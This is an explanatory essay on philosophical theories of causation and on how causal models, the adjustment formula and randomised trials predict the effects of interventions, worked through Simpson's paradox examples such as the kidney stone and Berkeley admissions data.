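# Predicting the effects of interventions without a metaphysics of causation

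## What causation is, and why the question is unsettled

Causation is the relation between a cause and its effect, such as the relation between a spark and the fire it starts. Doctors, engineers, historians and courts all look for causes, and anyone who acts to bring something about relies on beliefs about what causes what. Philosophers who study the metaphysics of causation ask what causation fundamentally is and what makes a causal claim true. They have several rival theories and no agreed answer.

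A doctor deciding whether to prescribe a drug for high blood pressure can ask three questions. The first is what will happen to the patient's blood pressure if the doctor prescribes the drug. The second is through what chain of intermediate steps, or mechanism, the drug will produce its effect. The third, the metaphysical question, is what more there is to the drug causing a fall in blood pressure than the fall coming after the drug. The doctor needs an answer to the first question. The central issue is whether people can answer it, and have good grounds for their answer, while the third stays open.

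Some practitioners have assumed that they can predict the effects of interventions without settling what causation is. In *The environment and disease*, the British medical statistician Austin Bradford Hill (1965) wrote that he had neither the wish nor the skill to discuss the philosophical meaning of "causation". He thought the decisive question for preventive medicine was whether changing some feature of the environment would change how often people fall ill. How the change produced this effect was a separate question that might take a great deal of research to answer.

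The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation* takes the opposite view. Physicists can ignore disputes about what quantum mechanics means because their calculations yield extremely accurate predictions. On this view, causation has no such calculating device, so a judge or public health official who reasons about causes cannot ignore the conceptual debate. This argument therefore depends largely on whether causal models can serve as such a device. A causal model is a set of variables with arrows or equations that show which variables respond directly to changes in which others.

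### Hume's problem

In *Of the Idea of Necessary Connexion*, a section of his eighteenth-century *Enquiry concerning Human Understanding*, David Hume set the problem that later theories of causation try to solve. He held that every idea copies some earlier impression, something a person has sensed or felt. He then looked for the impression behind the idea of a necessary connection, the tie that supposedly makes an effect follow from its cause.

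Hume did not find the power of a cause in the outside world. When one billiard ball strikes another, an observer sees the first ball move and then the second, but nothing that binds the two motions together. Hume added that if this power were visible, people could foresee an effect the first time they saw its cause, and nobody can.

Hume concluded that people learn even what their own will can do by seeing what follows what, as they do with billiard balls. People seem to feel their own power when they move an arm, but a man whose arm has just been paralyzed feels the same power when he tries to move it, and the arm stays still. The will also acts first on muscles and nerves, which the person is not aware of.

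That leaves repetition as a possible source of the idea of necessity. The hundredth collision contains nothing that the first one lacked, but by then the observer expects the second ball to move. Hume took this felt expectation to be the idea's only source, and wrote that events "seem conjoined, but never connected".

Hume's argument is about what people can know. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the argument changes the question from "What is necessary connection?" to "How do we know about necessary connection?", and leaves open that necessary connections exist even if nobody has reason to believe in them. Hume also did not want people to stop using the concept of cause. He thought the only immediate use of the sciences was to teach people how to control future events by their causes, and he found it remarkable how badly people understood the relation this use depends on.

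### Regularities, correlations and confounders

If we only ever observe regular succession, perhaps causation is nothing more than that. On the regularity theory, one event causes another when the first precedes the second, the two are adjacent in space and time, and events of the first kind are regularly followed by events of the second kind. Kistler (2025), in *Metaphysics of Causation*, a survey of the main theories, repeats the classic objection of Hume's contemporary Thomas Reid that day regularly follows night, yet night does not cause day.

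Replacing mere regularities with laws of nature is of limited help, because a law can hold without specifying the direction of causation. For example, a law of physics relates a pendulum's length to the time it takes to swing, so either can be calculated from the other. But the swing time does not cause the pendulum to have the length it does.

Regularities also have exceptions. Kistler notes that the drug benfluorex causes fatal heart failure in only some cases. An obvious repair is to require only that causes make their effects more probable.

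Suppose someone keeps a diary for 100 days and records each day whether it rained, whether a neighbour left home with an umbrella, and whether there was a traffic jam. The figures are invented.

| | Neighbour took umbrella | Neighbour left umbrella at home |
|---|---|---|
| 20 rainy days | 12 jams in 15 days (0.8) | 4 jams in 5 days (0.8) |
| 80 dry days | 2 jams in 10 days (0.2) | 14 jams in 70 days (0.2) |
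| All 100 days | 14 jams in 25 days (0.56) | 18 jams in 75 days (0.24) |

The probability of an event is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how likely the event is. People often estimate it by how frequently the event happens. There were 32 jams in 100 days, so the probability of a jam is about 0.32. A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given another. The probability of a jam is 0.56 given that the neighbour took the umbrella, and 0.24 given that the neighbour left it at home. Two things are correlated when the probability of one differs according to whether the other is present, as it does here.

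Rain brings out the umbrella and slows the traffic. The umbrella itself does not cause the jams. Rain is therefore a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables correlated even if neither affects the other. Among rainy days alone, or dry days alone, a jam is equally likely with or without the umbrella. The correlation is still useful for forecasting, since anyone who sees the neighbour set out with an umbrella should expect slow roads, but hiding the umbrella would not change the traffic.

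Confounders can reverse a correlation as well as create one. Kistler describes a study of thyroid disease in which smokers had a higher twenty-year survival rate than non-smokers. When the researchers compared people of similar age, smokers had a lower survival rate in six of the seven age groups, and in the seventh the difference was minimal. The smokers must have been younger on the whole, and younger people are more likely to be alive twenty years later.

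So a theory that defines causes as raising the probability of their effects has to add "once the confounders are held fixed". But a confounder is a common cause, so the definition now uses the word it was meant to explain. Kistler concludes that people can learn about causes from probabilities only if they already have some causal knowledge. This may be tolerable for a statistician who knows a fair amount about rain and traffic, but it fails a philosopher who wants to know what causation is.

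### Three other accounts

Hume defined a cause by regular succession, then restated the definition "in other words": had the first object not existed, the second would never have existed either. Hume apparently did not notice that this is a different claim. It is a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened had something been different, and the American philosopher David Lewis built a theory of causation on it in 1973. On this theory, the neighbour's umbrella did not cause the slow roads, since they would have been just as slow had the neighbour left it at home.

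Backup causes are harder to accommodate. Cells called microglia clear debris from the brain, and if they fail, other cells called astrocytes do it instead. When the microglia clear the debris, they surely cause the clearing, yet it would have happened without them. Lewis answered that cause and effect need only be the ends of a chain in which each event depends on the one before. That handles some of these cases, but not an example from Jonathan Schaffer, retold by Kistler, in which a major and a sergeant order a corporal to advance at the same moment. The major outranks the sergeant, so the major's order is plausibly the cause, although the corporal would have advanced without it. Interventionism, developed chiefly by James Woodward, also explains causal claims by counterfactuals, about what would happen if something outside the system changed one variable.

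Some metaphysicians think that regularities and counterfactuals are only symptoms of a real necessity underneath. For David Armstrong, a law of nature is a relation between universals, the general types that particular events share. Guillotining, as a type, necessitates decapitation, and each execution is an instance of that law. Critics, among them Bas van Fraassen, ask how a relation between types could guarantee anything about particular events. Kistler also worries that the theory explains something familiar by something more mysterious. Other philosophers place causation in the powers of things, so that an effect is what a power does when circumstances allow. But a power is causal by definition, so this account takes for granted the notion that Hume could not find.

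On the best-known process theory, a cause transfers some conserved quantity, such as energy or momentum, to its effect, as one billiard ball passes momentum to another when they collide. The theory is attractive because it makes causation something physicists can investigate. It also makes causation local, since it depends only on what happens between cause and effect and not on what would have happened elsewhere. The standard difficulty is omission. A gardener who fails to water a plant seems to cause its death but transfers nothing to it, and the same is true of a doctor who withholds a drug. A defender can reply that omissions are not causes, but then many ordinary causal judgments, including some that courts rely on, are false.

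### Russell's argument from physics

All these theories assume that there is something to explain. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell rejected this assumption in *On the Notion of Cause* (1912), where he called the law of causality "a relic of a bygone age". He observed that philosophers of every school supposed science rests on this law, yet the word "cause" never occurs in advanced sciences such as gravitational astronomy.

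The quip rests on two arguments. One concerns the form of physical laws. Astronomers use differential equations to describe bodies that attract one another. These equations relate the positions of the bodies to the way their motion is changing at each instant. Given the positions and velocities at one instant, the equations fix the positions at every other instant, earlier or later, so an astronomer can calculate a past eclipse in the same way as a future one. The equations do not mark one state as producing the other; in Russell's words, "there is merely a formula". The pendulum raised the same difficulty.

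The other argument is that the principle "same cause, same effect" yields laws that either have exceptions or cannot be applied. Suppose that putting a penny in a ticket machine causes a ticket to come out. An earthquake might wreck the machine before the ticket comes out, so the penny alone does not ensure the ticket. One can add to the cause everything in the surroundings that might interfere, but a cause described so completely will almost certainly never occur again, and a law with a single instance is useless for prediction.

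Russell agreed that daily life contains dependable sequences: stones break windows, and matches light when struck. He thought such rough regularities were useful, especially in the early days of a science. He was even willing to call the earlier event a cause in this weak sense, and accepted that night would then count as the cause of day. His attack therefore leaves people with regularities they can use for everyday forecasts, but it doesn't give the diarist with the umbrella the means to tell which sequences can be exploited.

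Few philosophers fully accepted Russell's view. Jovanović and Lazarević (2025), in *How Causal Realism Survived Russell's Attack*, report that causal realism, the view that causal relations are objective features of the world, is still dominant among philosophers of causation. Their main reply is that causation need not appear in the equations to be real. Physicists stopped treating heat as a fluid and explained it by the motion of particles, but nobody concluded that heat is an illusion. Causation might likewise rest on physical facts that are not themselves causal, and its direction in time might come from elsewhere in physics, perhaps from the tendency of disorder to increase. According to PhilPapers' summary of *causal eliminativism*, Russell himself later became more accepting of causal terms in science. The summary also describes a "neo-Russellian" position on which causation is real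 at the level of ordinary things but absent from fundamental physics.

### Where the debate stands

Most of the theorists wanted a reductive account, one that says what causation is without using causal notions. Kistler finds that every attempt to give one that covers all uses of the concept has failed. Some philosophers have responded by treating "cause" as a family of concepts, each useful in its own setting. Kistler prefers to combine two of the approaches, with causal models describing how types of event depend on one another and physical processes connecting the particular events.

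Opinion in the profession is just as divided. Bourget and Chalmers's *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey* reports the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on 100 questions, and PhilPapers' *Causation* gives the answers of the 892 who responded to the question about causation. About 37% accepted or leaned towards a counterfactual or difference-making view and 23% towards a process or production view, while 21% took causation to be primitive, which means that nothing more basic explains it. Another 12% were undecided, and only 4% agreed with the early Russell that causation does not exist. The disagreement is therefore mostly about what causation is rather than whether it exists, and no account has a majority.

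Work on causal inference has continued while the question of what causation is remains unsettled. Jovanović and Lazarević observe that recent theories built on statistical models, graphs and equations set aside the metaphysical dispute rather than reject realism, and focus on how to find causal relations and use them.

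## How a causal model predicts the effect of an action

A causal model is a way of writing down knowledge about what affects what, so that anyone can calculate from it what an action would do. The diarist, for example, already knew that rain affects both the umbrella and the traffic, which the figures in the umbrella diary do not show.

### The parts of a causal model

A causal model has variables, equations, arrows and background factors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates them with a gas grill. A variable is anything that can take different values. Here the gas knob, the gas level and the flame each run from 0 (off) to 3 (high), and the meat runs from 0 (raw) to 3 (well done). Three more variables are either 1 or 0: whether the gas is connected, whether someone presses the igniter, and whether the meat is on the grill. The equations are:

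- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

Each equation has one effect on the left and its direct causes on the right. The modeller draws the graph with an arrow from every variable on the right to the variable on the left, so the flame receives arrows from the gas level and the igniter. Unlike the equations, the graph shows only which variables respond to which, not by how much. Whether a cause counts as direct depends on which variables the modeller includes. If the grill model also had a variable for the grate's temperature, the flame would act on the meat through the grate.

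The equations of a causal model have a direction, unlike an ordinary equation such as the pendulum's, which can be solved in either direction. The left-hand variable responds to changes in the right-hand variables, but changing it by some other means does not affect them. For example, cooking the meat in an oven would not light the grill. The modeller has to supply this direction, which Russell could not find in the formulas of astronomy.

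Four of the grill's variables, including the knob, are not on the left of any equation, so their values come from outside the model. Other influences are left out entirely. For example, the model has no variable for oxygen, because the modeller assumes there is enough for a flame. When omitted influences vary, the modeller gives each variable X a background factor U, which stands for everything else that affects X, and assigns probabilities to the possible values of U. The equation for X then has the form X = f(direct causes of X, U). In the standard case the background factors are independent, so learning the value of one gives no information about the others. If an omitted influence affected two variables, their background factors would be correlated, and the model would have a hidden confounder.

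### What counts as an intervention

An intervention changes one variable from outside the system and can affect the outcome only through that variable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* sets out the four conditions in James Woodward's exact version of this idea. Let X be the variable being changed, Y the outcome, and I whatever changes X.

An intervention I on X must be the only cause of X, so that the usual causes of X no longer affect it. Suppose X is the reading on a barometer and Y is a storm. Low air pressure causes both the low reading and the storm. Hanging a small weight on the barometer's needle changes the reading but doesn't meet this condition, because the needle still moves with the air pressure. The altered reading therefore still falls before storms, and an observer might wrongly conclude that the barometer causes them.

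The intervention I must not affect Y except through X. Giving patients a useless drug breaks this condition if the experience of being treated helps them recover (the placebo effect). Patients who take the drug then do better than those who receive nothing, although the drug itself has no effect.

The intervention I must not be an effect of something that influences Y by a route that bypasses X. An experimenter who looks up the air pressure and turns a barometer's needle to match it violates this condition. The experimenter has full control of the needle and chooses freely where to put it, but the reading still predicts storms because the air pressure guided the choice.

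The intervention I must also leave every other cause of Y unchanged, except those on the route from I through X to Y. A doctor breaks this condition by starting a patient on a new blood-pressure drug and stopping the old one on the same day. If the patient's blood pressure changes, the doctor cannot tell which decision changed it. This condition overlaps with the ban on routes that bypass X.

The definition of an intervention does not refer to human beings. A natural process counts as an intervention if it meets all the conditions, and many deliberate human actions do not meet them all. Critics have called the definition circular because its conditions use causal words such as "affect".

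The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who did much to develop causal models, defines an intervention as an operation on the model that replaces the equation for X with one that sets X to a chosen value and leaves the other equations alone. His definition does not specify how anyone could set X to that value. Woodward's conditions describe what would have to happen in the world for Pearl's operation to represent it correctly.

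### Calculating with do(X = x)

Pearl writes do(X = x) for an intervention that sets X to the value x. An observational prediction gives P(y | x), the probability of y given that X happens to be x, whereas an interventional prediction gives P(y | do(x)), the probability of y if someone sets X to x.

To answer the second question, one deletes the arrows into X, sets X to x, and recalculates the rest of the model. Suppose the gas is connected, the knob is at 3, someone has pressed the igniter, and the meat is on. The equations give a gas level of 3, a flame of 3 and well-done meat. Then someone overrides the burner, perhaps by lighting a little kerosene, so that the flame is 1. The modeller replaces the flame equation with Flame = 1. The meat equation still holds, so the meat comes out rare. The gas level stays at 3, because nothing in its equation has changed.

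If the gas is connected and the igniter pressed, someone who walks past the grill and sees a low flame can take it as a sign that the knob is on low. The person with the kerosene can't draw this conclusion, because the flame no longer depends on the knob.

The same steps work with probabilities. If the arrows form no loops and the background factors are independent, the probability of any combination of values is a product with one factor for each variable, namely the probability of its value given the values of its direct causes. In the diary, rain has no causes in the model, and the umbrella and the jam each depend only on rain. So:

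P(rain, umbrella, jam) = P(rain) × P(umbrella | rain) × P(jam | rain) = 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.12

That matches the 12 days out of 100 on which all three occurred. If someone now forces the neighbour to carry the umbrella every day, rain stops influencing the umbrella, and the middle factor drops out. The other factors stay as they were. The result, called the truncated factorisation, has this general form:

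P(x1, ..., xn | do(xk)) = the product, over every variable except Xk, of P(xi | direct causes of Xi)

The formula applies to combinations in which Xk has the chosen value, and every other combination has probability zero. In the diary example, if the neighbour is forced to carry the umbrella, the formula gives 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for a rainy day with a jam and 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for a dry day with a jam, so the probability of a jam is 0.32. It is also 0.32 if the neighbour is forced to leave the umbrella at home. In the observational data, the probability of a jam was 0.56 on days when the neighbour carried the umbrella and 0.24 on days when the neighbour didn't.

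The most common use of the truncated factorisation involves a treatment X, an outcome Y, and a confounder Z that affects both. The product is P(z) × P(x | z) × P(y | x, z). Setting X deletes P(x | z), and adding up what remains over the values of Z gives the adjustment formula:

P(y | do(x)) = sum over z of P(y | x, z) × P(z)

By the ordinary rules of probability, the observational figure is:

P(y | x) = sum over z of P(y | x, z) × P(z | x)

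The observational and interventional figures are averages of the same success rates and differ only in their weights. The observational figure weights each group by its share of the people who got treatment x, while the interventional figure weights each group by its share of everyone.

A real study may record dozens of variables, and the analyst must choose which to adjust for. Pearl's back-door criterion gives a sufficient condition. A set of variables is enough if none of them is an effect of X and together they block every path between X and Y that begins with an arrow into X. Holding a confounder fixed blocks the path that runs through it. But adjusting for every available variable is unsafe because holding a common effect of two variables fixed can create a correlation between them. On the grill, the flame is a common effect of the gas and the igniter. The gas level alone gives no information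 about whether someone pressed the igniter, but if the gas is on and the flame is off, then nobody pressed it.

Sometimes no recorded set of variables meets the criterion, because an important confounder is missing from the data. Pearl's do-calculus, a set of rules for rewriting expressions that contain do, can still yield the effect in some of these cases. In others, the data and the graph together are not enough to determine the effect.

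An interventional prediction also differs from a counterfactual about a particular case. Suppose a patient did not recover, and nobody knows whether the patient took the drug. To work out whether the patient would have recovered with it, a doctor has to use the bad outcome as evidence. The outcome makes it more likely that the patient did not take the drug and that the patient has a weak immune system. A doctor deciding whether to treat the next patient does not need this reasoning. Some statisticians prefer to avoid counterfactuals altogether. *Causal Inference* (2025), a comparison of statistical frameworks, describes a decision-theoretic approach that refers only to decisions, observations and consequences.

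### The kidney stone data

Charig, Webb and colleagues (1986), in *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi by open surgery, percutaneous nephrolithotomy*, compared ways of removing kidney stones. Treatment A was open surgery, and treatment B was a keyhole operation through a small puncture. They counted a treatment as successful if, after three months, the stones were gone or smaller than 2 millimetres. Each group had 350 patients, and B succeeded more often. B also cost less, at an estimated £1,861 per patient compared with £3,500 for A.

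*Causal Inference in medicine and in health policy, a summary* (2021) sets out the same results by the size of the stones:

| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones (357 patients) | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones (343 patients) | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All 700 patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Open surgery (A) did better than B with both small and large stones, but worse overall. This reversal is an instance of Simpson's paradox, named after the statistician Edward Simpson for a 1951 paper, though Karl Pearson and Udny Yule had described similar effects around 1900. It arose because large stones are harder to treat and doctors mostly reserved open surgery for them. About 75% of the patients who had A had large stones, compared with 23% of those who had B.

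To predict what would happen if every patient received the same treatment, let Z be stone size, which affected both the doctors' choice and the outcome. Small stones made up 357 of the 700 cases, or 0.51, and large stones 0.49. The adjustment formula gives:

- P(success | do(A)) = 0.93 × 0.51 + 0.73 × 0.49, or about 0.83
- P(success | do(B)) = 0.87 × 0.51 + 0.69 × 0.49, or about 0.78

By coincidence, the adjusted figures are almost exactly the raw ones with A and B swapped. The model predicts about 583 successes if all 700 patients had received A and about 545 if all had received B.

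A rough calculation of sampling error puts the true gap between the treatments anywhere from about one percentage point in B's favour to twelve in A's. There may also be confounders besides stone size. Léon Bottou's *Confounding*, a post about the study, gives the example of an experienced surgeon's availability, which could have influenced both the choice of operation and how well it went. The table doesn't show whether adjusting for this would reverse the conclusion again.

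The calculation also assumes, as Bottou states explicitly, that success depends on the patient's condition and the procedure, and that this dependence stays the same when doctors change how they choose procedures. Without this assumption, the 93% success rate among the 87 patients with small stones who had open surgery would be little evidence of how the other 270 would have fared with that surgery.

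### The same numbers with the opposite advice

Suppose the numbers in the table stay the same, but A and B are now two drugs for some illness. The third variable is the patient's blood pressure a week after starting the drug, with normal pressure in place of small stones and high pressure in place of large ones. Each drug affects blood pressure, which affects recovery. Suppose also that nothing that affects recovery influenced who got which drug.

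Under this description, B brought 270 of its 350 patients to normal blood pressure, and A only 87. Z is now a mediator, an intermediate step between treatment and outcome, so the arrow runs from X to Z instead of from Z to X. The product of factors becomes P(x) × P(z | x) × P(y | x, z). Setting X deletes P(x), and summing the remaining product over the values of Z gives P(y | x), the raw success rate. The predicted success rates are therefore 78% for A and 83% for B, so the doctor should prescribe B.

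Adjusting for blood pressure here would be a mistake, because it would leave out one of the main ways B helps people. It would calculate A's success rate as though 51% of the patients who took it had normal blood pressure, when A achieves this in only 25%. *Causal Confirmation Measures* makes the same contrast between stone size and blood pressure, and also accepts the overall figures when the third variable is a mediator.

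The right calculation also depends on the question, as a well-known example published by the philosopher Germund Hesslow in 1976 shows. Contraceptive pills promote thrombosis (blood clots) through a chemical in the blood, but they also prevent pregnancy, which is itself a cause of thrombosis. A calculation of the pill's overall effect on a woman's risk should not hold pregnancy fixed if she could become pregnant, but if she will not become pregnant in any case, only the chemical's effect matters.

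In early data on Covid-19, the proportion of known cases that ended in death was higher in Italy than in China overall, but higher in China within every age group. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) draws an arrow from country to age in its causal model, because the ages of people who catch the disease differ between the countries. Under that model, someone who wants the total effect of country on the death rate should not adjust for age. A 70-year-old patient comparing the two countries would look at the figures for people of that age.

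Pearl uses this distinction to explain why the reversal seems paradoxical. He argues that people's surprise rests on a sound principle about actions. If an action raises the probability of success in every group, it must raise it in the whole population, provided that the action does not change who is in which group. Open surgery does not change how large the stone was beforehand, so the principle applies, and A is the better operation overall if the adjusted figures are right. The drugs do change who has normal blood pressure, so the principle does not apply to them. People go wrong by reading the percentages in the table as the effects of actions, when they are only frequencies among the patients who happened to receive each treatment.

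### What the data leave open

The two versions of the table have the same numbers but require opposite choices, so no statistical method that uses only the numbers could give the right advice in both. More generally, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021), a model with a mediator can generate any data that a model with a confounder in its place can. Both graphs have an arrow between every pair of variables, so neither rules out any pattern of correlations. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright used such reversals in an argument about which strategies are effective. Pearl (2013), in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, noted the irony that educators once used the paradox to argue for teaching statistics and have since begun using it to show the limits of statistical methods.

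Adjusting for a confounder can change the comparison between treatments much more than it does in the kidney stone study. *Replacing the do-calculus with Bayes rule* (2019) gives an invented table in which 56% of the people who had one treatment had a good outcome, against 54% for the other. If the third variable is a confounder, the adjusted figures are about 44% and 64%, so the treatment that was slightly behind is about 20 points ahead.

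Equations raise the same difficulty. Suppose that measurements of X, Y and Z fit these two, where U and V are independent background factors:

- Y = 2X + U
- Z = X + 3Y + V

Substituting the first equation into the second gives Z = 7X + (3U + V). Replacing the second equation with this one gives a model with the same solutions, and so the same correlations. But an intervention that raises Y by 1 raises Z by 3 in the original model and has no effect on Z in the new one. In the new model, U is part of the background factors for both Y and Z, so those factors are not independent. A researcher who is confident that no unmeasured factor affects both Y and Z can therefore reject the new model, but the measurements alone do not justify that confidence.

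Data can sometimes help determine which way the arrows point. Suppose two variables are independent but become correlated once a third is held fixed, as the gas level and the igniter do once we know whether there is a flame. If there are no hidden confounders and no accidental cancellations, the only graph that fits this pattern has arrows from both variables into the third. Many other patterns fit several graphs. For example, a chain from X through Y to Z, the same chain reversed, and a common cause Y of X and Z all imply the same independences.

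### Where the arrows come from

Where the data do not determine the arrows, modellers rely on experiments, background knowledge, and assumptions they may not be able to check. The owner of a gas grill, for example, can do the experiments in a minute by turning the knob and watching the flame, then pressing the igniter with the gas off.

In the kidney stone case, the arrows come from background knowledge. The stone was there before the surgeon chose an operation, so the choice cannot have affected its original size. *A causation coefficient and taxonomy of correlation/causation relationships* (2017) considers several diagrams for these data and selects the one in which stone size affects both treatment and recovery, because doctors took size into account when deciding whom to send to surgery. Neither fact is in the table, so a reader who knew only the numbers could not choose among the diagrams.

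Pearl proved that the probabilities determine the graph completely if the modeller knows the order of the variables in time, there are no hidden confounders, every combination of values has a nonzero probability, and the graph has no superfluous arrows. Assumptions about the form of the equations can also help determine the graph. When the equations are linear and the background factors are independent and do not follow a bell curve, the modeller can tell from the probabilities which of two variables is the cause. Each result replaces one kind of causal assumption with another, and the assumption that there are no hidden confounders is usually the hardest to defend.

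When there may be a hidden confounder, the right answer may be neither the raw figures nor the adjusted ones. *Resolution of Simpson's paradox via the common cause principle* (2024) examines cases in which an unobserved common cause affects the variables in the table. Different candidates for that common cause lead to different answers, so a doctor who suspects that surgeons' experience matters cannot answer the question by picking the row that looks more sensible.

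### What a randomised trial does to the graph

A randomised trial carries out the intervention in practice. In a trial of a drug for high blood pressure, a coin toss or its equivalent decides who takes the drug and who takes a placebo, an inactive pill that looks the same. Education and health insurance, which influence who takes the drug outside the trial, no longer do so. In the graph, a single arrow from the coin replaces every arrow that used to point into the treatment, including arrows from confounders that nobody has measured or thought of. No back-door paths remain, so P(y | do(x)) equals P(y | x), and the researchers can simply compare the success rates of the two groups.

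If a coin toss had decided between open surgery and the keyhole operation, about 51% of the patients in each group would have had small stones. If the success rates for each stone size had stayed the same, the raw rates would have been about 83% for open surgery and 78% for the keyhole operation. Simpson's paradox cannot arise when the third variable is uncorrelated with treatment.

Assigning a drug by coin toss satisfies some of Woodward's conditions better than others. If patients follow their assignments, the coin is the only cause of who gets the drug, and nothing that affects recovery influences how the coin lands. But the toss can still affect recovery other than through the drug, since patients who know they are being treated may feel better for that reason, so the control group needs a placebo. If some patients stop taking their tablets, other factors again influence who takes the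 drug, because the people who stop are unlikely to be a random selection. Chance can also put more of the severe cases in one group, although this imbalance tends to be smaller in larger trials.

Randomised trials also need assumptions linking arrows to probabilities. Suppose a coin toss decides which patients take a drug, and those who take it recover more often than chance would explain. To conclude that the drug helped, the researchers have to assume that the coin toss and recovery would be uncorrelated if no causal route connected them. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines, who wrote one of the standard works on causal models, point out that this assumption is a special case of the principle behind the factorisation, and that anyone who relies on randomised trials already accepts it.

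Many randomized trials will never take place, because doctors are reluctant to choose at random between a major operation and a minor one when they think they know which the patient needs. The kidney patients were not randomly assigned to treatments, so the prediction that open surgery would succeed in about 83% of cases depends on the assumption that stone size was the only thing that affected both the doctors' choices and the results.

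## Effective strategies and the limits of correlation

An analyst who uses the kidney stone records to predict the effect of an operation has to know that stone size influenced the surgeons' choices, and the records do not contain that fact. Someone who distrusts the notion of a cause might hope that larger records would close the gap, so that people could choose their actions from correlations alone. Cartwright (1979), in *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies*, argued that they could not. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

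1. Some strategies are effective and others are not, and which ones are effective is a matter of fact.
2. People cannot tell them apart by the probability of the goal given the strategy.
3. People can tell them apart by comparing cases with and without the strategy while holding fixed all the other causal factors for the goal, and nothing else.
4. Correlations alone do not settle which factors are causal.

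So the difference between effective and ineffective strategies depends on causal laws, such as the law that smoking causes lung cancer.

Cartwright contrasted causal laws with laws of association, which state how often things occur together or how quantities vary together. Russell had held that laws of association are the only laws, and that nobody can derive causal principles from them. Cartwright agreed with the second claim and concluded that science needs both kinds of law.

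### The insurance letter

The argument starts from a letter Cartwright received from TIAA-CREF, a company that insures college teachers. The company wrote that it would be false to tell her she would live longer if she owned one of its life insurance policies. Yet its policyholders did live longer, on average, than the customers of commercial companies that serve the general public.

The first premise requires only that the company's denial is either true or false, whatever anyone believes or wants. Cartwright's other example is malaria. In her telling, canal builders in Central America discovered that spraying oil on the swamps stopped the disease from spreading, while burying contaminated blankets was useless. The oil would have worked whatever the builders believed about malaria, and whether or not they cared about it. Whether spraying was worth the money does depend on what people value.

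The second premise concerns decision theory, the formal study of how to choose. Decision theorists need to measure how well each action serves a goal, and when Cartwright wrote, they customarily used conditional probability. By that measure, a strategy S is effective for a goal G if P(G | S) is greater than P(G).

In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 people hold a TIAA policy. Of these 200, 160 have healthy habits, compared with 240 of the other 800. Whether or not they hold a policy, 60% of people with healthy habits reach the age of 85, and 30% of everyone else. Then 54% of the policyholders reach 85 (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3), but only 42% of the whole group (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.3). By the customary measure, the policy is an effective way to live longer, even though it has no effect on survival in this example.

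Conditional probabilities can also hide a real effect, as the overall survival rates did in the thyroid study. In Cartwright's example, smokers have less heart disease than non-smokers because they exercise much more, and a person who relied on the overall figures would take up smoking to protect their heart.

### Averaging over the other causes

Cartwright's repair is to compare people who are alike in every other respect that bears causally on the goal. A causal factor for G is anything that brings G about or prevents it. If there are n such factors besides S, and each is either present or absent, there are 2ⁿ possible combinations, and she calls the jth of them K_j. The strategy S is effective for G if:

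sum over j of P(G | S, K_j) × P(K_j) is greater than sum over j of P(G | K_j) × P(K_j)

The sum covers only the combinations still possible for the person deciding. Someone who certainly exercises looks only at people who exercise, while someone who may or may not exercise averages over people who do and people who don't.

In the insurance example, healthy habits are the only other causal factor, so there are two combinations. Whether or not they hold a policy, 60% of people with healthy habits reach 85, as do 30% of the rest. Both sides of the comparison therefore come to 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.42, so buying a policy is not an effective strategy for reaching 85.

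The left-hand side is the adjustment formula, with the K_j in place of the stone-size groups. If the strategy is uncorrelated with any other causal factor, P(K_j | S) equals P(K_j), and the left-hand side reduces to P(G | S), as it does in a randomised trial.

Allan Gibbard and William Harper had already noticed the problem and proposed replacing the conditional probability with the probability of a counterfactual, here the probability that Cartwright would live long if she bought the policy. Cartwright thought the suggestion apt but complained that nobody knew how to measure such a probability. Her own formula contains only probabilities of actual events, which statisticians can estimate in the usual ways once they know what the K_j are.

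### Departments and roller skates

Cartwright's fourth premise is that correlations do not settle which factors belong in the K_j, and her main example is a study of graduate admissions. For the autumn of 1973, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted about 44% of 8,442 male applicants and 35% of 4,321 female applicants. An associate dean feared a lawsuit and asked the statistician Peter Bickel to look at the figures, according to the Refsmmat Report's *Simpson's Paradox and Statistical Urban Legends* (2016), which corrects the claim in many textbooks that somebody sued the university for discrimination.

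Bickel, Eugene Hammel and William O'Connell compared men's and women's chances of admission department by department. Each department made its own decisions, and in most of the 85 departments women had about the same chance as men, or a better one. Women had tended to apply to departments that admitted a small share of their applicants, such as English, rather than those that admitted a large share, such as mechanical engineering.

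The six largest departments received more than a third of all applications. Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, a chapter of a statistics textbook, give these figures:

| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted | Men applying | Women applying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
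| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |
| All six | 45% | 30% | 2,691 | 1,835 |

About half of the men applied to departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants, but only 7% of the women did. To remove this difference, Freedman and colleagues weighted each department by its share of all 4,526 applicants, using the same weights for both sexes. The weighted average admission rate is 39% for men and 43% for women. Cartwright's formula averages in the same way, with the departments as the K_j.

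Suppose a university answered a charge of sex discrimination by sorting applicants according to how well they roller-skate. In an invented example, one department admits 60 of its 100 male applicants and 40 of its 100 female applicants. Among the good skaters, it admits 56 of 80 men (70%) and 15 of 20 women (75%). Among the poor skaters, it admits 4 of 20 men (20%) and 25 of 80 women (31%). Women do better than men in both groups, yet nobody would accept this as a defense. If the two groups were fields of study with separate admissions, the same figures would be a fairly good defense.

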